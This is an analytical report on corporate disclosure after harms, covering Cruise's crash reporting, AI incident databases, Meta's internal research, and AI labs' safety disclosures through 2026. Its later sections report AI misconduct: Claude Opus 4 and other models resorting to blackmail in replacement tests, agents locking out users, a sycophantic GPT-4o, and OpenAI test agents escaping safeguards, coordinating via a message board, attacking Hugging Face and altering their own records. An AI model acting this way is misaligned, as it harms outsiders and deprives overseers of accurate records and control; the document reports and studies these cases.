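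- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)**, which regulates taxi services, got a phone call based on talking points that omitted the dragging. The caller said he had offered to play the video, but the CPUC analyst did not remember an offer. On 19 October Cruise sent the video with written answers, which said that the car had pulled over but not that a woman was under it.
- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials** saw the full video without interruption. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes.

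Two of the four Cruise employees at the San Francisco meeting had never seen the full video. One compared the moment the car started moving again to a "jolt of lightning". People who could see the end of the video evidently understood it, so the plan might have worked with a better connection. But when the plan failed, Cruise's staff did not tell the regulators what they had missed. According to second-hand accounts, one employee said after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet".

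The messages in the report are unusually direct evidence of how fear of blame can affect disclosure. Cruise's executives were trying to avoid blame for a collision that another driver had caused. They gave everyone the facts that cleared the company, but in most cases left out the part of the accident that its own car had caused. Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to a "myopic focus" on the press, poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

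The written reports to NHTSA look more careless than defensive. A paralegal drafted the first without knowing about the dragging. Before filing the update, he asked colleagues for news about the incident and the woman's condition. He took a reply about her condition to mean that there was no news at all, so he repeated the old description. However, a senior lawyer who was asked to approve the first report had discussed the dragging that same morning. Some employees later argued that the form covered only the collision, although it called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

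Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. But the firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's. State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

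In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, but companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so it doesn't establish what any particular employee intended.

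### Punishment for the crash or for the account of it

The consequences for Cruise differed in their stated reasons:

| Consequence | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| DMV suspends driverless permits, October 2023 | The car's behaviour and the incomplete account |
| Recall of all 950 cars, November 2023 | The car's behaviour |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | The incomplete account |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | The incomplete account |
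| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | The incomplete account |

The three financial penalties come to about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told or failed to tell regulators. NHTSA's *Consent Order* concerns only crash reports and leaves a separate investigation of the cars open. The state penalty was explicitly for withholding information. Cruise had offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had failed to give the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that total of $112,500, the maximum allowed, according to Claims Journal (2024). In its earlier order summoning Cruise to a hearing, the CPUC had also accused the company of misleading the public about its dealings with the commission. Cruise paid the injured woman separately, in a settlement that SFist put at $8 million.

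The suspension did far more damage than the fines, and its cause is harder to determine. Until mid-October, the DMV seemed willing to let Cruise continue. The day after the crash, its director went ahead with a visit to Cruise's offices that had been scheduled to discuss a larger fleet. On 16 October, three days after the DMV received the full video, one of its officials was still talking about closing the incident and then moving on to the expansion, according to a Cruise employee's message. By then, other officials were accusing Cruise of misleading them. A week later, a consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not been shown the full video. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit the next day.

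This sequence suggests that anger about the incomplete account was the deciding factor. But the DMV also wrote that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's other vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Those doubts were reasonable. According to the findings Cruise published, its engineers and an outside consultancy agreed that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled its whole fleet to update the software, according to Fortune (2024). If Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning, it might have avoided the fines but still lost the permit, at least for a while.

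Cruise had little to gain from hiding the dragging, even if it expected heavy blame for the crash, because the chance of discovery, *q* in the earlier calculation, was close to 1. San Francisco's officials had seen the full video on the first day, and the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise stopped driving nationwide. Its chief executive left, and nine others followed in December. The company attributed the December departures to its poor response to the crash, not to the crash itself. GM later ended the taxi service for good, but it may also have had commercial reasons, so the closure is weaker evidence of how much the crash or the response harmed Cruise.

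Federal prosecutors gave Cruise some credit for being open afterwards. They agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme. Their reasons included that Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published its findings and shared some privileged documents. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed usually advised clients against such openness after a data breach. Cruise may not have had much choice, since the state commission had ordered it to file the investigation report with its settlement proposal. Still, the prosecutors' terms gave other companies one reason to put their findings in writing.

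### Crash reports under federal order

The reports that Cruise got wrong exist because of an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving, or helping to drive, at any time in the 30 seconds before. The version in force in 2023 required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, an amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed these terms:

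- Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report less severe ones monthly.
- Less severe crashes of driverless cars count only if property damage reaches a threshold.
- Companies have to update a report only when they receive new information.
- If several companies are involved in a crash, usually only one has to report it.

A company's duty to report a driverless car incident depends on the outcome. If the car runs a red light and hits nobody, the company doesn't have to file a crash report, and the damage threshold excludes some minor collisions. European aviation law, by contrast, also covers near misses. In 2025, NHTSA aimed to reduce paperwork while keeping the safety benefits, but minor crashes can reveal faults that later hurt people.

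NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its description. If a company gets the description redacted, outsiders can still count its crashes, but they cannot compare its account with a witness's or a video.

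The counts are difficult to compare. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so a company with more crashes may have more cars on the road. Companies also differ in what they can detect. Driverless cars usually send detailed data to their operators, but a manufacturer of cars with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes. For the same reason, an AI lab that monitors its agents closely could look more dangerous than a lab that doesn't.

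NHTSA did get these missing figures from one company, Cruise, whose 2024 settlement required it to report how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they travelled in each zip code. Cruise also had to review its old crash reports, and it added missing details about the automated system's role to four of them, all concerning low-speed crashes without severe injuries. A serious crash had prompted the review, so similar gaps may remain in the reports of companies that have not had such a crash.

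### Databases built from news stories

No comparable duty covered AI systems in general during these years, so volunteers and researchers collected incidents from the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. Its founders modelled it on aviation's accident records and hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) began in 2019. Anyone can submit a case to either collection, usually as a news article, and editors decide whether to include it. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks incidents in real time to inform policy. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, note that the monitor did not accept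 public submissions.

AIID held 547 incidents in September 2023, 657 in May 2024 and 962 in March 2025. AIAAIC held 905 in May 2024. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, give a higher figure for AIAAIC, of more than 1,100 in July 2023, but that included controversies as well as incidents. Dixon and Frase present AIID's rapid growth as a sign that AI incidents are becoming more common. They may well be, but the count alone cannot establish it. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

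*N* = *U* × *r* × *s*,

where *U* is how much people use AI, *r* is the number of incidents per use, and *s* is the share of incidents that reach the press and then the database. Only *N* is known. It rose by 76% between September 2023 and March 2025. If use tripled in that time and *s* stayed the same, AI became about 41% safer per use. If use did not change, it became 76% more dangerous. And if journalists or editors became more diligent, the figures may say little about safety.

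Under-reporting is the share of incidents that are not reported, 1 − *s*. Estimating it would require an independent count of incidents, like the US inspectors' count of harm in hospitals, and news articles cannot provide one.

The value of *s* is probably low and probably varies from one kind of incident to another. Journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial, and AIID's articles are almost all in English. The Guardian was the largest source in May 2024. Seven contributors, counting all anonymous ones as a single contributor, had supplied more than 70% of AIID's incidents, and four named people had supplied about half. If one of them stopped submitting for a while, AI could appear to have become safer. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. As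 Agarwal and Nene point out, companies get nothing in return for submitting a case, unlike American pilots who report to NASA.

Near misses are even scarcer. AIID's definition of an incident includes "near harm", so its editors could accept them, but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that the databases do not track them. The disagreement matters little in practice, because events that harm nobody rarely make the news. If an AI agent does something uninstructed inside a lab, as happened in 2026, the editors of a database that relies on the press will usually hear of it only if the lab or an employee discloses it.

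### Who responds after an AI harm

The databases are more useful for studying what companies say once an incident is public. Since 2023, AIID's editors have tried to mark articles that contain an official response from the company or person allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues sorted all 962 incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then read 638 articles about the 48 incidents with a marked response, and compared similar incidents with and without one.

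The editors had marked 163 articles as responses, but only five, or 3%, met the database's own definition, which requires the company to acknowledge the incident publicly and on its own initiative. They included Microsoft's post about Tay, Google's statement about Gemini, and a response from a security company whose robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In each case the company could hardly have denied what had happened. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from, and no company appeared to have submitted its response directly to the database.

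Most of the other articles reported what victims, parents or politicians had said. Some quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, in which the company often shifted the blame. When an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could adjust it to their own practice.

Richards and colleagues also concluded that identifying a responsible party does not make a response more likely. The same organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a marked response. But an unknown company cannot respond, so the responses to deepfakes must have come from other people, such as the parents and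 legislators who reacted when fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey school. The figures show that the public can react strongly when nobody can be held responsible, but they don't show that identifiable companies are less forthcoming.

The findings on legal pressure are more relevant to disclosure, though they rest on very few cases. Seven incidents with a recorded response involved users harmed by a system that one organisation had both built and run. In three of them, authorities held the organisation to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a brief acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. The victim's status may also matter. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it began a formal inquiry within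 a month.

The database probably misses some explanations, so companies may explain their AI failures more often than its records indicate. In January 2024, Cruise published a long investigation of its own conduct with a technical analysis attached, which should count as a detailed official response. Richards and colleagues found no response with that much detail in data they downloaded 14 months later, so the database's editors had apparently not marked it. The database also doesn't show why the other companies kept quiet. Some may have feared lawsuits, while others may have noticed that silence did them little harm.

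## 2021 to 2025: Internal research and published safety tests used against the companies that made them

The public databases mostly record events that outsiders noticed. Companies know much more about their own products because they survey users, run experiments and look for faults. Critics have used such findings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a larger scale than against any AI lab. Meta's response is the closest available evidence that exposing a company's internal research can lead it to do less research.

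### Meta after the 2021 leak

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, now Meta, gave journalists and Congress thousands of the company's internal documents, including studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. On one slide, researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company answered that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. That October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to staff that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world suggests to them that it is "safer not to look at all". He had an obvious interest in making the critics seem irresponsible, but he also had the power to stop such research at his company.

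Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had restricted their work after the leak. One of them, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, gave the details to a Senate hearing. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) said that researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said that Meta limited the questions they could ask, softened or deleted findings, had recordings and notes destroyed, and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. In one of his surveys, 44% of people who used Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said that Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

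Ten U.S. senators (2025) added details from the whistleblowers' documents in a letter to Zuckerberg. One researcher had said that bullying and grooming of young people in virtual reality went unstudied. Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image, and Meta rejected proposals to study those subjects. Its legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and reputational risk. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the six whistleblowers also alleged that the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

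In his written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying the disclosure had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". He replied that the disclosure rested on six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

### Four messages about lawyers' advice

A court order now supports part of the whistleblowers' account. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, summarises four documents that a judge read privately in the District of Columbia's case against Meta. In the documents, written between November 2022 and July 2023, Meta's researchers passed on what its lawyers had told them. The lawyers had advised researchers to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.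 They had also tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate.

Meta disputed what the messages meant. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, a spokesperson called them "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted any research findings. The judge found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but that was enough for the messages to lose attorney-client privilege.

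Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and let Meta keep them privileged. One court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The D.C. appeals court declined in July to overturn the original order, according to a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The courts disagreed about whether Meta could keep the advice secret, but none found that the lawyers had not given it. The California rulings also don't settle Sattizahn's claim about destroyed recordings, because they covered only the research in the four documents.

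Business groups defended Meta by arguing that its lawyers had done nothing unusual. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) says that lawyers routinely warn companies about documents an opponent might obtain, and cites a guide titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. This may be right as a legal argument. But if such advice is routine, defensive documentation is too, and the practices that Schwarcz and colleagues found after data breaches extend to research on whether a product hurts people. AI labs probably get the same advice, since they hire from the same pool of lawyers.

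### The halted study

The best-known allegation concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study that began before the leak. Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms say the company then cancelled further work and internally dismissed the result as a product of the "existing media narrative". Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that one employee insisted the result was valid and another compared silence about it to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

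Meta says it stopped the project because the method did not work. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and may report feeling better because they expect to. According to Legal Reader, a spokesperson said the work was a pilot to find out whether Meta could overcome this problem, and that it could not. The problem is real, because researchers cannot hide from people whether they are using Facebook. This problem does not explain the alleged remark about media coverage, but the filing quotes fragments of documents that were not public when the filing appeared. If Meta stopped the project in 2020, the leak cannot have been the reason.

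### Fear of blame or lack of interest

Some of what the whistleblowers described has little to do with fear. Sattizahn said that even before the leak, managers rejected simple safety measures because they might reduce use of the product. He also said that Meta opened a virtual reality app to children without any safety research, to "boost user engagement". In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage, who had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, told senators that Meta was uninterested in its users' safety. A company that doesn't care what a study would find may drop it even if nobody would blame the company. The lawyers' messages are better evidence of fear because they give legal risk as the reason. Meta was already facing many lawsuits when the messages were written, so they show the effect of litigation more directly than the effect of the leak.

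The law also gave Meta a reason to avoid finding out which users were under 13. Under American children's privacy rules, a general website takes on extra duties once it has actual knowledge that a user is under that age, and the senators' letter describes Meta's lawyers as trying to avoid that knowledge. This kind of blame depends on what the company knew rather than on the outcome, so forgiving companies for bad luck would not change it. In the worked example of the lab deciding whether to test, it is part of *B*, what the lab stands to lose by finding a fault.

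In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle the claims of most American states, a week after 29 of them went to trial against it. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its rivals adopt similar protections for children, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that suits by individuals and school districts continue. The full sum would cost Meta about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which Ortutay and Chan (2026) put at $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

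The D.C. attorney general said when announcing the deal that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", News From The States reported. The states complained that Meta had designed its products to keep children hooked and had lied about the dangers. The settlement doesn't show how much of the money was for harm and how much for deceit. If Meta had published its findings in 2020 and changed the products, the same research might have helped its defence. A cautious executive could still read the attorney general's statement as a reason to commission less research.

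The settlement's terms do little to make Meta study its users. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists time limits for teenagers, a ban on misleading statements about safety and an independent auditor with wide access to information, but no duty to research harm. The auditor may discover what Meta knows, but will have no studies to read on questions Meta never researched. In the school districts' case, the allegations against Google, TikTok and Snapchat are less detailed than those against Meta, possibly because those companies behaved better or because they left fewer documents to quote.

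### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail headlines

Meta's studies became public through a leak and lawsuits, whereas AI labs publish some of their most embarrassing results themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had left it only two choices, to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. When the emails described the new system as more capable and as having the same values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. When it had more choices, it tended to plead with managers instead.

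In other tests, the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. It often locked the user out of systems or emailed journalists and the authorities.

People who heard about the results secondhand could easily miss the test conditions. TechCrunch's headline read that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". A hurried reader could think this had happened to Anthropic's own engineers, although the article explained the test. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, posted that the model would contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral. After an outcry, he deleted the post and explained that this happened only in tests with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. By then Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had called the behaviour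 a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off.

Some of the criticism was based on an accurate reading of the research. A business that lets an AI agent send email has good reason to ask whether the agent might mistakenly report the business to the police, even if only rarely. In the July 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming by AI models relied too much on striking anecdotes, made too little use of control conditions, and described models in terms that assumed human motives.

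People who defended publication, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that the public knew about the behaviour only because Anthropic had looked for it and reported it. They argued that rival models might do the same, and that punishing the one lab that disclosed it would teach the others to keep quiet. The May headlines had singled out Anthropic, but a study it published in June, *Agentic Misalignment*, found the same behaviour in competitors' models. The study tested 16 models from several developers in a similar blackmail scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

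Anthropic published more after the bad press. It released the code for the June study so that others could repeat it, and in August it and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. This counts against a simple version of the theory that blame silences labs, though only for a lab with unusual incentives. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so frankness helps it with customers and recruits. Testing its rivals' models also spread the blame across several companies. The reaction may have had more effect on labs with similar unpublished tests, but outsiders could not know. Nobody had been hurt in any of these tests, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence of how a lab would behave after a test that did real damage.

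### OpenAI's flattering model and its figures on distress

OpenAI had to explain a failure that its users had already seen. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation, then a much longer one on 2 May. OpenAI admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

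Few of the breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed would have let a client write that, because a future plaintiff would learn from it that the company had a warning and overrode it. The frank version came after the short one had failed to satisfy people, so criticism seems to have led OpenAI to disclose more, as we would expect from the balance between *b* and *c* when everyone already knows about the incident. Later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked labs how they respond to incidents, and OpenAI cited the withdrawal as proof that it could quickly replace a faulty model around the world.

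OpenAI's second disclosure, in October 2025, covered something outsiders could not have measured. The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) names mental health as a subject on which OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic.

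By then OpenAI already faced a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. They sued in August and amended their complaint in October to argue that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide, citing successive versions of the behaviour guidelines it publishes for its models. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic.

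Publishing the guidelines therefore gave the plaintiffs material they might otherwise have had to obtain through discovery. OpenAI published the figures on distress two months after the first suit, so they cannot have prompted it, and the suit did not stop the company from publishing them. OpenAI may have expected the figures to help it. It released them while announcing that a new version of the model gave far fewer bad answers in such conversations, and 0.15% sounds small even though it represents many users. A lab under threat of lawsuits might well publish such numbers when it can also report an improvement and withhold them when it can't.

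### Late and missing documents

In 2025, several system cards were published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and a short model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, according to Wan and colleagues.

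Fear of blame could produce this pattern, but so could competition between labs. A system card takes weeks of work by people the lab also needs for the launch, and a company that waits for it may lose customers to a rival. Google said its first release was experimental. Nobody has made public a lab's internal account to compare with a 2025 system card, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

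### The fall in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the size of the training data to whether they report misuse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Much of this 17-point drop has causes other than growing secrecy.

One is that the companies changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 with an average of 21.5. Nine companies received scores in both years:

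| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | The company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | The company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | The index's researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | The company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | The company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | The index's researchers |

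The average score for these nine companies fell from about 55 to 49. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers had made the index harder. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. A company that prepares its own report can also include facts it has never published, whereas the researchers can use only the public information they find. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, which probably explains part of their decline.

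Some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the provider of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, and neither disclosed this information in 2025. OpenAI had also once described how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its usage rules, but for a later model, o3, Wan and colleagues found only a remark that it can refuse some requests for images. Fear of blame might produce this kind of vaguer wording, although nothing in the earlier description would obviously have embarrassed the company.

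Companies mostly withheld information about how they build models, not about what goes wrong with them. Scores were lowest for training data, where the threat of lawsuits is real but comes from copyright holders. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Google said it withheld information about computing power to protect trade secrets and security, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason for not disclosing 27 of the 100 items. Companies would be unlikely to admit that they feared blame, but these reasons are believable. The work of preparing a report also mattered. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare one, down from 14 the year before, and one that refused said its staff were too busy.

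The index found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results attract customers, while risk results could increase liability. That is a reasonable guess, but liability does not vary enough among American companies to explain why IBM publishes and Google doesn't. IBM sells to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and so ask more questions. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that also sell to consumers. If customers can push a company to 95 points under the same laws, fear of lawsuits is at most part of the reason others score 35.

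The index cannot show how Anthropic reacted to the blackmail headlines, because it scored Claude 4, the model those headlines were about. Its questions on incidents were new in 2025, so they cannot show a trend either.

### What labs said about reporting incidents

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents to the authorities and found no information on one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Labs may have internal procedures that they don't publish. OpenAI said it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but its answer described how it contains incidents and did not commit it to telling anyone outside the company. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model posed a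 serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Both statements concern dangerous capabilities and would not clearly cover an agent that deleted a customer's files. Labs wrote more specific disclosure rules in 2026.

The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the fullest answer. It reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one live drill in the past year and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. Chinese law already requires providers to report illegal content and misuse, so Z.ai had less freedom to stay silent than the American labs. All the companies' answers in the survey, including Z.ai's, were self-reported.

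American labs disclosed much more about crimes that other people committed with their models than about actions the models took without instruction. OpenAI published eight reports on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025, with the names of the groups involved and the number of accounts it had closed. Anthropic published two in 2025. In these reports, the blame falls on a fraudster or a foreign government, and the lab is the one that caught them. When a model acts without instruction, the only ones to blame are the model and the company that made it. The difference is consistent with labs disclosing more when the blame falls on somebody else. It may also reflect habit, because computer security has had conventions for sharing threats for decades and AI failures have not. An agreement among the largest American developers to exchange information likewise covered security flaws,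 threats and dangerous capabilities, and the institute could not establish how they used it.

The imbalance persisted into the next year. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and rated progress on disclosing incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leaders and limited among the rest. Some organisations voluntarily reported security incidents but often overlooked broader harm to users and society. The public still could not tell how common serious incidents were.

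## July to November 2026: How labs disclosed actions their AI agents were not told to take

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Unlike the fictional company in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, Hugging Face was real. It had no part in OpenAI's test, and nobody had told the agents to interact with it. By the end of November, it was public that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all taken actions affecting outsiders without being told to. Most of these incidents happened during tests, as in the example of Lab B, so they are the closest real evidence of what labs do when a test goes wrong.

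| Case | When the agents acted | When the lab noticed | When it told those affected | How the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | Questions about what OpenAI had left out; an EU inquiry |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister announced it on 23 September | Rebuke for delay, a parliamentary hearing, plans for a regulator |
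| Google's Gemini and three companies | Nearly two months before the public learned | Unclear | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment | Criticism of delay |
| Anthropic and 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | By 9 October | Anthropic's report of 9 October | White House demand for immediate disclosure |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic's report and a police statement, 9 October | Police called the delay "unacceptable" |

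### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were taking a computer security test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models have. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. The company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

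One day is fast, but OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. The victim had already gone public and would probably keep looking for the intruder, so the chance of discovery, *q*, was high.

OpenAI's account, published on 26 August, also includes information that outsiders could not have found. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another on a message board. In early July, the agents caused an outage. Security staff repaired the problems they found and let testing resume, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. OpenAI published this even though a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company had a warning six weeks before the attack. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is fair but presents one company's failure as everybody's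 problem.

The account does not explain why the May observation went no further. The team may have feared blame. They may also not have thought of the observation as reportable, like the hospital staff who did not report events for that reason.

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate on site for six days between late July and mid-August. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

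METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR stated that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also set the scope, which was the larger restriction. The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. METR therefore could not establish who knew what in May, or why the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

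METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its staff knew their report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on a lab's permission has a reason to soften the wording of a report, much as the lab's own lawyers do, but the investigator's motive is to persuade the next lab to grant access. METR's readers know about this pressure but cannot tell which sentences it changed.

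The evidence was also imperfect. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it said these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had managed to make a small part of the record differ from what they had done. A lab that relied on such records could publish a false account without knowing it.

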